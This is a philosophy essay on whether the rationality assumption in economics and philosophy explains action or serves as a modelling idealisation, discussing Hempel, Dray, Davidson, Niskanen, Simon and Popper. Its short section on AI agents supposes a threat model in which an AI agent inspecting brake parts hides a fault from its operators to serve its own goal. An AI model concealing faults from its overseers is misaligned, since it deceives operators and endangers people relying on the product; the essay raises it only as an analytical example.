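# Rational agency as an explanation of action or as a modelling idealisation

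## The rationality assumption and two ways of reading it

Much of economics, and a good deal of political science and philosophy, rests on the rationality assumption, which is that an agent has consistent preferences and picks the option she expects to satisfy them best. Economists use it to work out how buyers will respond to a tax, political scientists to work out why people vote or stay at home, and philosophers of action to explain what separates an action from a mere bodily movement. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and the difference matters when someone describes a person, a firm or a machine as a rational agent.

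Suppose a worker in a brake parts factory notices a hairline crack in a batch that has already passed inspection, and she has to decide whether to tell her employer. If she does, she may be thanked, or she may get a reputation as a troublemaker. If she says nothing, probably nobody will find out. She reports the crack, and an observer says that she chose rationally.

The observer may mean that her reasons produced the act. She went to the manager's office because she wanted to keep her good standing and believed that a report would serve that end better than silence. On this explanatory reading, the rationality assumption states a cause of, or a reason for, what the agent did. But the observer may have no opinion about the worker's thinking. Perhaps the observer advises the firm on its reporting rules and wants to know whether a bonus for reports would reveal more faults. The adviser then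 assumes that every worker has the same simple psychology and varies only the bonus. On this idealising reading, the rationality assumption is a simplification that holds psychology fixed while the modeller studies other factors.

A single discovery can disprove one of these claims without affecting the other. Suppose the worker tells a friend that she did not weigh her options. She saw the crack and walked to the office, as her father would have done. If she is right about herself, the explanatory claim is false. The adviser can still use the model as long as the number of reports across the factory rises with the bonus roughly as predicted. If the number does not rise, the model is in doubt even if this worker deliberated carefully.

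### Preference, utility and expected utility

Both readings share a formal vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Preferences count as consistent when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally, in which case she is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A. For example, a worker who would rather tell her manager than tell the regulator, and would rather tell the regulator than keep silent, should also rather tell her manager than keep silent.

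Philosophers dispute both conditions. Probably not everyone can compare a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty, and failing to do so does not seem irrational. Someone might also violate transitivity by comparing one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by beauty, and so end up with circular preferences.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, she can rank the options and number them, giving higher numbers to those she prefers. Those numbers are utilities. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the philosophy of economics, stresses that utility only indicates a place in this ranking. It is not pleasure or usefulness, and people do not seek or accumulate it. A worker who "maximises utility" does whatever she most prefers among the things she believes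 she can do, and the phrase does not specify what that is.

Uncertainty calls for more than a ranking. The worker does not know how her manager will react, so she has to compare gambles. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Say that a report has a 60% chance of earning thanks (utility 100) and a 40% chance of earning her a bad name (utility 20). If she keeps silent, there is a 90% chance that nobody finds out (utility 70) and a 10% chance that a brake fails and an inquiry learns that she knew (utility 0). Then:

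- Report: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68
- Keep silent: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 63

She reports, by a small margin.

The figure of 70 needs some justification, since a different figure could reverse the result. Frank Ramsey proposed a method for assigning such figures in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built it into a theorem about when an agent's preferences fit the expected utility rule. The method sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100, then offers the worker a choice between undiscovered silence for certain and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a 70% chance of the best, undiscovered silence has a utility of 70. The end points are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to settle the choice. If the four outcomes are numbered 4, 3, 2 and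 1 in order of preference, reporting wins by 3.2 to 2.8. Raising the second number from 3 to 3.9 keeps the same order, but silence then wins by 3.61 to 3.2. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people, since one worker may be delighted with an outcome she rates at 70 while another is unhappy with an outcome she rates the same.

The same calculation shows how the adviser uses the assumption. If the worker's managers become more vindictive while her utilities stay the same, she stops reporting once the chance of a bad name passes 46.25%, because silence then has the higher expected utility. The adviser models her change in behaviour as a response to her changed situation, keeping her psychology fixed.

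The word "preference" also has two similar readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment, which explains the choices that follow from it. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, identifies preference with the pattern of choice itself. Preferences are then automatically complete, because a person always does something. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that economists cannot really be using this notion, because people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Romeo does not prefer death to eloping with Juliet. He takes poison, although he could still elope with her, because he believes she is dead. Similarly, a worker who keeps quiet because she wrongly thinks the reporting line has closed has not revealed a preference for silence.

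This is a strong objection to defining preference by choice alone. It helps less in deciding between the explanatory and idealising readings, because a modeller can include both beliefs and preferences in a model without claiming that either exists in anyone's head.

### Thin and thick rationality

Thin rationality requires only consistent preferences, so a worker can meet that standard whether she cares about her pay, her conscience or humiliating her supervisor. Thick rationality adds an assumption about what the agent wants, such as money. The political scientist James Johnson relied on this distinction when he defended rational choice theory against a hostile book by Donald Green and Ian Shapiro. In *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (1996), he called the thin concept "nearly empty" and of almost no use in empirical work until someone specifies people's goals, attitudes to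 risk and information.

Green and Shapiro had complained that theorists abuse this freedom by adjusting the goals or the information when a prediction fails, while keeping the assumption of rationality. Johnson thought this was ordinary good practice, because a failed model suggests that the modeller has misdescribed the situation and should describe it better. He is surely right that one failure should not bring down a whole tradition of research. But if the goals are always open to revision, evidence bears only on the thick version, and we learn very little about what the worker will do from the claim that she is rational in the thin sense. This is awkward for the explanatory reading, because an account of her report does not explain much if a small change to her supposed goals would have made it fit her silence equally well.

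Whistle-blowing illustrates a related limit of the idealising reading. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) asked how readily a regulator should act on tip-offs and how hard it should punish the firms it catches. They took competing psychological theories of why employees come forward and turned each into a rule of behaviour. The best policy depended on which theory they used, and it generally involved neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of complaints, even when pursuit cost the regulator nothing. So the adviser in the brake factory may ignore how a worker reaches her decision but not her motives, because a wrong guess about those could lead to the wrong policy.

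The contrast between thin and thick rationality can be confused with the philosopher Jon Elster's contrast between thin and *broad* rationality. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains the broad theory as an inquiry into whether beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. In a thick account, we might add that the worker wants money, whereas in a broad account we would ask whether she has good grounds for thinking the crack harmless.

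### Two subjects called "agency theory"

"Agency theory" names two bodies of work that have little to do with each other. In philosophy, the theory of agency is about what it is to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard theory, which holds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. Turning on the light is intentional, because you wanted to see and believed the switch would help. Alerting the burglar is also your action, but only because you did it by intentionally turning on the light.

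Economists and management scholars use "agent" differently, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. Their agency theory deals with delegation, in which a principal relies on an agent who has different aims or knows things the principal does not. The factory owner is a principal and the worker an agent. The owner cannot watch every inspection, so must think about pay and monitoring. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in *Agency Theory*, list the usual assumptions. Both parties put their own gain first, they differ in their attitudes to risk, and information is unequal. Both are also "boundedly rational", meaning that they cannot foresee everything that might happen. Writing the contract does not require a view about the causes of action.

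The question of whether the rationality assumption explains action or is a modelling idealisation arises in both philosophy and economics. The standard theory in philosophy takes the explanatory reading, since it treats mental states as the causes of action. Its instrumentalist rival, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Dennett, allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. Similarly, economists who design a contract for a self-interested worker may believe that workers are self-interested, or they may want to see what the contract would do if workers were.

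### Useful fictions, real mechanisms and the purposes of a theory

The political scientist Paul MacDonald (2003), in *Useful Fiction or Miracle Maker*, divides defenders of rational choice into two groups. Some treat rationality as a useful fiction and judge it by the predictions it yields. Others treat it as a real mechanism and hold that the theory explains people's behaviour because people do reason roughly as it describes. Evidence that voters never calculate anything counts directly against the mechanism view, whereas defenders of the fiction would ask whether the predictions had become less accurate.

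MacDonald's believers in a mechanism hold the explanatory reading. The other camp matches the idealisation reading less closely, because an idealisation can be partly true. The adviser's model gets the worker's mind wrong but may still be right that the bonus brings in reports. DesRoches and Wells allow for this case in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*. They point out that every theory leaves things out and therefore contains some false statements. Following the philosopher Uskali Mäki, they ask whether a theory captures the causes that matter and whether its falsehoods do any harm. Truth still matters on that standard, but not every assumption has to be true.

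DesRoches and Wells propose that disputes over what rationality "really" is are usually disputes over which questions to ask. They argue that a concept of rationality carries explanatory commitments, which are researchers' "commitments to how they understand the explanandum", the thing they want to explain. They identify three. The first is whether to look inside the agent for psychological mechanisms (internalism) or treat behaviour as if it maximised something under constraints (externalism). The second is whether the account stops at brain states, at individuals, or at markets and institutions. The third is whether the aim is to explain how something works or to forecast what will happen next. They classify Gary Becker's economics as strongly externalist, predictive and about aggregate behaviour. Amartya Sen, for whom rationality means subjecting one's choices and goals to reasoned scrutiny,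 has the opposite commitments, with an internalist and explanatory concept of the individual agent. Viktor Vanberg falls somewhere between them and explains behaviour by evolved programmes inside the person.

The scheme is useful because it separates commitments that usually occur together. The explanatory reading usually goes with internalism and the idealising reading with externalism, but someone can set individual psychology aside and still want to explain why reports rise when managers stop retaliating, rather than merely forecast the rise. One worry is that if each concept is judged only by its own question, no evidence will ever count against any of them. Mäki's test partly addresses this, since an omission can be harmful even for the question the modeller chose. DesRoches and Wells concede that they drew their examples from unusually reflective writers and have not tried the scheme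 on everyday research, where an author may shift between commitments without noticing.

### The question about AI agents

A present-day AI agent starts as a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Finally, they run it in a loop with tools. The model produces text, ordinary software carries out any command in that text (such as a web search or a piece of code), the result is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. People who worry about such systems write threat models, which are accounts of how a system could cause harm, together with the assumptions about the system on which those accounts depend. For example,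 a threat model might describe an AI agent that inspects brake parts and hides a fault from its operators because exposure would interfere with some goal of the agent's.

That last clause applies the rationality assumption to a machine and can be read in both ways. It might mean that the system contains something like a preference, which causes the concealment. Or the threat model might hold the system's inner workings fixed, in a deliberately simple form, so that we can find out what its training and situation would reward. Which reading do arguments about AI risk need, and which of their conclusions would still hold if AI agents turned out not to have consistent preferences?

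## Rational choice as the explanation of an action

The observer in the brake factory can explain the worker's report by her rationality only if three conditions hold. First, she cared about her good standing and thought that a report would protect it. Second, reporting was rational given that desire and belief. Third, the desire and belief produced the report. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. She may never have thought about her standing. She may have cared about it but believed that her manager punishes anyone who brings bad news, in which case reporting was a poor way to protect it. Or she may have had the right desire and belief but gone to the office out of habit.

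Philosophers argued for years about whether the claim that her reasons produced the act belongs in the explanation at all.

### Dray's norm and Hempel's missing premise

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular facts. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he gives the example of John Dewey washing dishes. Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and put them upside down on a plate. Bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and then shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. Anyone who knew these facts and the gas laws could have expected the bubbles to behave as they did.

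William Dray, a philosopher of history, thought that we explain human actions differently. We understand what someone did once we see that it was the appropriate thing to do in her situation. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out his scheme beside Hempel's. Applied to the worker, Dray's goes like this:

1. The worker was in a certain kind of situation.
2. In that kind of situation, the thing to do is to report.
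3. Therefore, she reported.

Hempel objected that step 2 expresses a norm, and a norm can't explain why she did in fact report. He put two descriptive premises in its place:

- The worker was a rational agent at the time.
- Any rational agent in that kind of situation will probably report.

Hempel seems to be right that Dray left something out. A colleague with the same wants and beliefs might find the same crack and say nothing because she is too tired to think it through. The norm applies equally to both women, so it cannot explain why only one reported the crack. In *The Concept of Rationality and the Logic of Explanation by Reasons*, Hempel distinguishes the empirical hypothesis we offer about the reasons that moved an agent from our appraisal of the act as rational in light of those reasons. Dray's scheme contains only the appraisal. Still, Hempel's law is believable only because reporting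 makes sense for someone in that position, which was Dray's point.

### Davidson on "because"

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did more than anyone to end that consensus, with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

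Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides Davidson's position into an account of what reasons are and the claim that reasons cause actions. An agent's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Davidson argued for the causal claim on the grounds that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason.

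Suppose the worker also dislikes the inspector who passed the batch, and knows that a report will embarrass him. She now has two reasons to report, either of which would make reporting sensible, but she acts only on her concern for her standing. Dray's scheme cannot show which reason she acted on, because both made reporting appropriate. Hempel's scheme, as it stands, cannot show this either, because a rational agent in her situation would probably report whichever reason moved her. Davidson thought that the reason she acted on must be the one that caused her to go to the office.

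Davidson's opponents had argued that a reason cannot cause the action it explains, because causes and effects must be distinct and a reason is bound up with the action's description. If we learn that a woman was protecting her good name, we redescribe what she did, so we seem to have one event under two descriptions. Davidson replied that describing a pain as "the pain that the dentist's drilling caused" does not make the pain and the drilling one event.

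Davidson's positive argument is less secure because it works by elimination. As Speaks presents it, the main reason to treat reasons as causes is that nobody has a real alternative. Rival proposals, on which a reason explains an action by placing it in a context or pattern, leave Davidson's question unanswered, because her report fits a pattern of spite as well as it fits one of prudence.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, calls Hempel an early supporter of the causal view they share, but disagrees with him about laws. He holds that we can know that her concern for her standing caused the report without knowing any law that connects such concerns with such reports. Social scientists often take the causal view for granted. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, holds that all explanation is causal, that intentions can be causes, and that rational-choice explanation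 is one kind of explanation by intentions.

### When the right cause works in the wrong way

Davidson also raised the best-known difficulty for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

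The same thing could happen in the factory. The worker wants the crack discovered without having to accuse anyone, and she knows that if she dropped the part at her manager's feet, he would see the crack. The idea makes her hands shake, and she drops the part. Her desire and belief made the act rational and caused it. Yet she did not choose to drop the part, so an observer who explained the incident as a rational choice would be wrong.

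The standard theory of action rules out such accidents by requiring that the desire and belief work "in the right way", but it is hard to say what that way is. Speaks describes one attempt, which separates the things we do directly, such as opening a hand, from the things we do by means of them, such as exposing a fault. On this account, the worker opens her hand intentionally only if she guides the movement throughout, and she exposes the fault intentionally only if she brings about the exposure roughly as she planned. The accident does not meet the first condition, because she was not guiding her fingers.

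Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, argues that we need no general criterion, because each type of action has its own standard for a proper causal route. These standards may be enough to decide particular cases, though a single criterion would be simpler if anyone could find one. Davidson gave up looking for one, concluding that we cannot define the power to act freely without relying on the notion of intention. He admitted that this contradicted a footnote in his 1963 article, where he had been optimistic about finding a full set of conditions for intentional action.

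Officials almost always submit their budgets deliberately, so social scientists can usually ignore accidents like the climber's. But the climber's case does affect what counts as evidence, because showing that a motive produced some behaviour may not show that the person chose it.

### The evidence an explanation needs

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) apply this to social science in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*. If a model is meant literally, as an account of what the agents had in mind, deriving the observed behaviour from plausible preferences is not enough to explain it. The agents must also have got from their beliefs and desires to the act by practical reasoning, that is, reasoning about what to do.

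In the brake factory, the observer needs more than the fact that 68 is greater than 63 to explain the worker's report. He needs some evidence, apart from the report itself, that she cared about her standing and expected thanks. He also needs evidence that these considerations led her to act, for example that she had kept quiet about an earlier fault when a vindictive manager was on duty. She need not have done any arithmetic, since people weigh things up without numbers. The observer can also ask her for her reasons. Davidson observed that we usually know our own reasons without gathering evidence about them, although we are sometimes wrong. So if she says that she was simply doing as her father would have done, her answer is strong evidence but not conclusive.

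Some models fail this test badly. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described addiction as a rational investment, in which the user weighs the growing enjoyment of a drug against its social and medical harms. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski regard this as an extreme case of a model that nobody can take seriously as psychology. They object less to the model's assumption that addicts can make such calculations than to its wrong account of why people take drugs.

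Modellers often answer that individual errors of reasoning cancel out over a large population. Random errors may do so, but psychologists have found many errors that are systematic rather than random, and whether those affect a model's result has to be worked out for each model. At most, this defence could support a claim about the population, not an explanation of what any one worker did.

### Niskanen's bureaucrat

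The economist William Niskanen built a model in 1971 to explain the growth of the public sector. He assumed that the head of a public bureau tries to maximise its budget, that the bureau sells to only one sponsor, such as a legislative committee, and that the sponsor has no other supplier. He concluded from these assumptions that the bureau produces more than the sponsor wants.

A simplified version with invented figures shows where the result comes from. A committee pays a bureau to inspect factories, at a cost of £1,200 per inspection. Each inspection is worth a little less to the committee than the one before, and Q thousand inspections are worth 2Q − 0.1Q² million pounds in total.

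| Inspections | Worth to the committee | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £3.6m | £2.4m | £1.2m |
| 4,000 | £6.4m | £4.8m | £1.6m |
| 6,000 | £8.4m | £7.2m | £1.2m |
| 8,000 | £9.6m | £9.6m | £0 |
| 9,000 | £9.9m | £10.8m | −£0.9m |

The committee would like 4,000 inspections, because that number gives it the greatest net gain. But suppose the head of the bureau knows what inspections are worth to the committee and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She asks for £9.6 million and promises 8,000 inspections. The committee is no worse off than it would be with no inspections, so it accepts, and it ends up with twice as many as it wanted. She cannot get a larger budget, because a larger programme would cost more than the committee is willing to pay.

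Her offer changes if she wants something else. If she hopes to move to a better job in another bureau and thinks a reputation for thrift will help, she offers 4,000 inspections for £4.8 million, and the overproduction disappears. If she wants a comfortable office, she offers 4,000 inspections for £6.4 million and spends the £1.6 million left over on furniture. In every version, her preferences are consistent and she picks the option that best satisfies them.

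Niskanen chose budgets as what bureaucrats maximise because, he proposed, a bureaucrat's salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the size of the bureau. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski find this unconvincing. The easiest way for a senior official to raise her salary is to get promoted to another bureau, and she may have to cut her present budget to do so. The sponsor also controls the bureau's funding. If the committee can order 4,000 inspections at cost, it makes no difference whether the head wants a larger budget.

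Her beliefs also matter. If she wrongly thinks the committee will never go above £6 million, she will ask for £6 million and promise 5,000 inspections. Someone who wants to explain a real bureau's growth in Niskanen's way therefore has to find out what its head wanted and what she thought she could get.

### Simon on where the predictions come from

Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and computing power, argued in *Human Nature in Politics* (1985) that the predictions of rational choice models in political science normally rest mainly on auxiliary assumptions about people's goals, their beliefs and the options they think they have, and rather little on the principle that people choose rationally.

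Simon's main example was Duverger's law, which holds that elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins tend to produce two large parties. The usual explanation is that a rational voter will not waste her vote on a candidate who can't win, and so chooses between the two front-runners. Simon noted that this voter must want the winner to be as high as possible on her own ranking of the candidates, believe that a single vote might decide the election, be confident that she knows who the front-runners are, and attach little value to showing publicly that her favourite has support. None of this follows from her being rational. A voter who uses her vote to express a preference is equally rational, and perhaps more realistic, since one vote always changes the count but hardly ever changes the winner.

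Simon made a similar point about a study by Douglas Hibbs of how the state of the economy affected support for British governments. Unsurprisingly, people who want prosperity vote for the party they expect to deliver it. The interesting finding was how voters formed that expectation. They compared the government's record with the opposition's when it was last in power, and gave more weight to recent years. Nobody could have deduced this from the assumption that voters are rational, because there are many other ways to judge a party.

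He saw the same pattern in economics. John Maynard Keynes explained long spells of unemployment by supposing that workers mistake their money wage for what the wage will buy. Robert Lucas, a far more orthodox economist, explained the business cycle by supposing that firms mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own industry's prices. In each theory a specific mistake produces the important result.

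It is difficult to measure how much an assumption contributes to an explanation. The budget-maximising bureaucrat would not have produced 8,000 inspections if she had wanted a larger budget but had not acted on that desire, so her rationality did contribute. But she was just as rational when she offered 4,000, so her rationality cannot explain why the committee got 8,000 instead. James Johnson conceded much the same when he called the thin concept of rationality nearly empty.

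Simon thought that people usually have reasons for what they do, so he did not consider them irrational. He also thought that a clever researcher can often discover those reasons. His view is compatible with the explanatory reading, but it rules out deducing what people will do from their circumstances and their rationality without studying how they see those circumstances.

### False psychology and flexible utility

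Critics of the explanatory reading often say that its psychology is false. Much of their evidence comes from experiments with money, such as the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, reviews cross-cultural studies in which players often did not behave like this and play differed considerably between cultures. He concludes that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their explicit payoffs.

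A defender can reply that the responder who turns down a low offer has a good reason, because she cares about fairness or honour. The experiments count against a thick theory on which people want only money, but they leave open whether she acted on her own preferences. This reply works less well for framing effects, in which people rank the same options differently when the experimenter changes the wording, because there the preferences themselves seem to be inconsistent. Elster now thinks that rational choice explains less than he once believed, and he doubts that real people perform the calculations in the mathematical appendixes of leading journals. He still thinks that a commonsense, qualitative version explains much everyday behaviour. This seems reasonable, since one worker may have reported a crack for a sensible reason even if other people are inconsistent.

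Hodgson argues that if a defender can always add another preference, such as one for fairness, then no behaviour could ever count against the theory. Some people will take $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average, but a defender can explain this by adding a dislike of risk. Someone who orders steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on the next may seem inconsistent, until we learn that she has seen an alarming television report about mad cow disease. Even if a person's preferences are circular, so that she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a defender can say that she met Z on two different occasions and that the two Zs were not quite the same thing.

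Hodgson argues that no observation could show utility maximisation to be false, and that we learn very little about any particular event from a theory that fits every possible one. He does not call the theory a tautology, because it could be false that people maximise anything.

This objection is very damaging to the view that fitting a utility function to someone's choices explains those choices, but less damaging to anyone who accepts Davidson's demand for a cause. If we say that the diner switched to fish because she was afraid of the beef, we are claiming that she saw the programme, believed it and acted on that belief. We can check these claims, and we may be wrong. A dislike of risk should also show up in her other choices, perhaps in the insurance she buys. The theory becomes empty when its defenders add preferences to fit a choice and never look for other evidence of them.

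### Rationality as a norm

Christine Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, argues that both sides in these disputes have mistaken the kind of claim they are arguing about. On her view, the rationality assumption is a judgement that someone has met a standard, rather than an empirical description of what goes on in people or a convenient fiction. We approve of rational choices and criticise irrational ones, and a traveller who agrees that the train is the most rational way to get to Berlin will normally be inclined to take it, whereas accepting a mere description does not motivate people in this way.

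She adds, following Davidson's later work on interpretation, that we could not attribute beliefs and desires without relying on this standard. When a man drinks from a glass, we take him to want water and to believe that the glass contains it, because that desire and belief would make sense of his drinking. Someone whose behaviour made no sense in this way would not count as an agent. Tiefensee concludes that nobody can find out by experiment whether agents are rational, because being minimally rational is part of being an agent.

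Tiefensee allows that people do irrational things, as long as these lapses are local and occur against a background of behaviour that makes sense. She also accepts that what people desire is open to investigation. If someone builds material self-interest into the definition of rationality, it is a further question whether actual people have that desire.

That concession matters a great deal for the explanatory reading. We wanted to know whether Niskanen's bureaucrat wanted a larger budget, and Tiefensee's argument does not settle that question. Hempel's objection to Dray also applies. Even if being an agent guarantees that she is broadly rational, it does not guarantee that she was rational when she wrote her budget request, or that she wrote it for the reason we attribute to her.

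Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, goes further and denies that we must present people as rational to explain what they do. One of the paper's three cases is a well-known experiment in which people saw four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to pick the cards that would test the rule that any card with an A has an even number on its back. Most turned over only the A. Few turned over the 3, although an A on its back would have refuted the rule. We can explain this by supposing that they reason from "if A, then even" and "A" to "even", but not from "not even" to "not A".

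His next case is a wishful thinker who sees that something has happened but denies it because she believes it would lead to something she dreads. No norm of reasoning allows inferring a belief from a wish, but her denial makes sense once we know that she does this.

The last case comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed with it. Villagers could see the difference in deaths, but mothers went on following local custom. A few may have given in to threats, as a woman who had moved to Bavaria from the north reported. Grüne-Yanoff argues that most just copied the women around them.

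In all three cases we explain what people did by their beliefs, desires and intentions, without having to approve of their reasoning. Grüne-Yanoff thinks an explanation has to make behaviour intelligible, by fitting it into a regular pattern of attitudes, and that this is a weaker requirement than making it rational. Tiefensee could accept the cases as local lapses, but then a fact about how these people reason, not a norm, explains what they did. The cases also show that explanation by reasons applies to more actions than explanation by rational choice. The worker who did as her father would have done may belong with the Bavarian mothers. If so, we can still explain her report by what was in her mind, even though she never chose it as the best of her options.

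### Rational choice as an empirical theory

Many economists see no need to study psychology, even if much depends on what particular people want and how they think. The philosopher Catherine Herfeld argued in 2014 that economists have mostly used rational choice as a flexible tool for building models, and that a detailed psychology would add little to economics. She thought that individual deviations cancel out in markets and that social phenomena emerge from people's interactions rather than being chosen by individuals. In *Rational Choice Theory between Causation and Explanation*, Harbecke (2024) accepts her account of how economists have used rational choice but rejects her conclusion, because he wants rational choice to be an empirical theory of how people decide.

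Harbecke draws part of his case from the philosophy of mind. Suppose that a shift in demand is something over and above the individuals involved and their physical make-up, and that it causes goods to move. Physics leads us to expect that this movement already has a complete physical cause. The shift in demand is then redundant as a cause, unless such events routinely have two sufficient causes. Harbecke infers that economists cannot treat markets as independent causes and ignore the individuals and their physical make-up.

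This argument helps him less than it seems to. Philosophers first used it against the idea that mental states, conceived as distinct from the brain, could move our bodies. If it rules out shifts in demand as causes, it equally rules out the bureaucrat's desire for a larger budget. And if the desire can be a cause because it is identical with something physical, perhaps the shift in demand can too.

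Harbecke's argument about explanation is stronger. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a better psychology might not improve economists' predictions, and points out that very different accounts of people can yield the same predictions. People might trade for their own benefit, out of an altruistic wish to please some future economist who will study their behaviour, or because they want to hurt themselves and feel terrible grief whenever they buy or sell anything. If all three accounts predict the same exchanges, we cannot tell from a successful prediction which of them is true. To find out, we have to investigate the mechanisms by which people decide, and Harbecke looks to behavioural economics and neuroscience for this.

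He expects these fields to extend rational choice theory by adding new terms to people's preferences and constraints. He mentions that they might refute it instead, but does not argue against this possibility at any length. Grüne-Yanoff's villagers are a reason to take it seriously, because a theory that allowed for blind imitation would be empirical and explanatory but hardly a theory of rational choice.

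Harbecke's argument also applies most clearly when we want to know why people acted as they did. If cheerful and grieving traders would respond alike, the argument has less force against someone like the adviser in the brake factory, who only wants to know how much behaviour will change.

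## Rational choice as an idealisation that holds other factors fixed

The adviser in the brake factory uses a model in which every worker knows what she wants, never misjudges a probability and always picks her best option. The adviser knows that nobody in the factory is like that, just as an engineer who ignores friction knows that real surfaces have it. Both need some reason to think that the false assumption will not lead to a wrong answer.

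Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, defines idealisation in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) as deliberately introducing distortion into a scientific theory. Philosophers often distinguish it from abstraction, which leaves something out without misdescribing it. Leaving a pendulum's colour out of a model is abstraction, while assuming that the pendulum swings without friction is idealisation. The adviser abstracts from the workers' taste in music and idealises their judgement.

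### Simplifying for now and simplifying for good

In a Galilean idealisation, a scientist simplifies a problem to make it manageable and expects to correct the simplification later. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses a standard example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the electron as if it obeyed Newton's laws, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the model, and his version accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. It gave the same results as Bohr's for speeds far below that of light, so physicists could see that Bohr's main results had not depended on the false assumption about speed.

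A minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to what the scientist wants to explain, and she does not plan to put the others back. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, trace this contrast to Weisberg, who holds that extra detail would not improve the explanation. A minimalist adviser would say that the workers' lapses of judgement do not affect how reports respond to a bonus, so including them would make the model longer but no more informative.

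These two defences of the rationality assumption have different weaknesses. The Galilean adviser must have some idea of what the corrected model would look like. The philosopher Robert Batterman has also pointed out that it is odd to justify a simplification on the grounds that someone will eventually remove it. The minimalist adviser needs to know that lapses make no difference, and cannot learn this from a model that contains no lapses.

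### Popper's almost empty principle

Karl Popper held that social science should always keep the rationality assumption, though he insisted that it was false. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), he compares a social explanation to a model of lunar eclipses. A lamp stands for the sun, and a wooden earth and moon circle on planes tilted towards each other, which is why only some full moons bring an eclipse. The model needs Newton's laws to make it move. A model of a social situation already contains people's aims and knowledge, and Popper thought it needed only one law to make it move, which is that people act appropriately to their situation.

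Popper called this principle "almost empty", since the description of the situation provides nearly all of the explanation. His counterexample to it was a flustered driver desperately trying to park where there are no spaces. But he advised social scientists to keep the principle when a model fails and attribute the failure to the description of the situation. We may learn more by discovering that we were wrong about what people wanted or knew than by discovering again that they sometimes act inappropriately. He also thought that the principle was usually close enough to the truth that any serious failure would lie mainly in the description, and that people who tried to replace it would end up building models arbitrarily.

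Popper applied the principle very widely. Winston Churchill remarked that wars are not won but only lost, which suggests that we should explain them by incompetence. Popper replied that incompetent generals act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and that even a madman does so, given his delusions. The principle then seems in danger of fitting any behaviour, which was Hodgson's complaint about utility. Popper answered that his principle cannot be a tautology, because tautologies are true and his principle is false. But it is hard to see how he can keep the counterexample. If we may explain the madman's actions by his mad view of the world, we can surely explain the driver's by his panicky view of the street, and then the driver also acts appropriately.

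Popper held that the rationality principle is false but a good approximation. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, rejects the common reading that people act appropriately most of the time, partly because Popper said the principle had little or nothing to do with whether people act rationally in most cases. Popper compared the principle to Newton's model of the solar system, which treats planets as points and leaves out meteorites. The model simplifies all the planets in the same way, rather than being right about most and wrong about a few. Miller takes the principle to combine one idealisation with two abstractions, and to be near the truth in the way that a partial description can be. It stops being useful for explaining the things it leaves out, such as why the driver keeps looking for a space.

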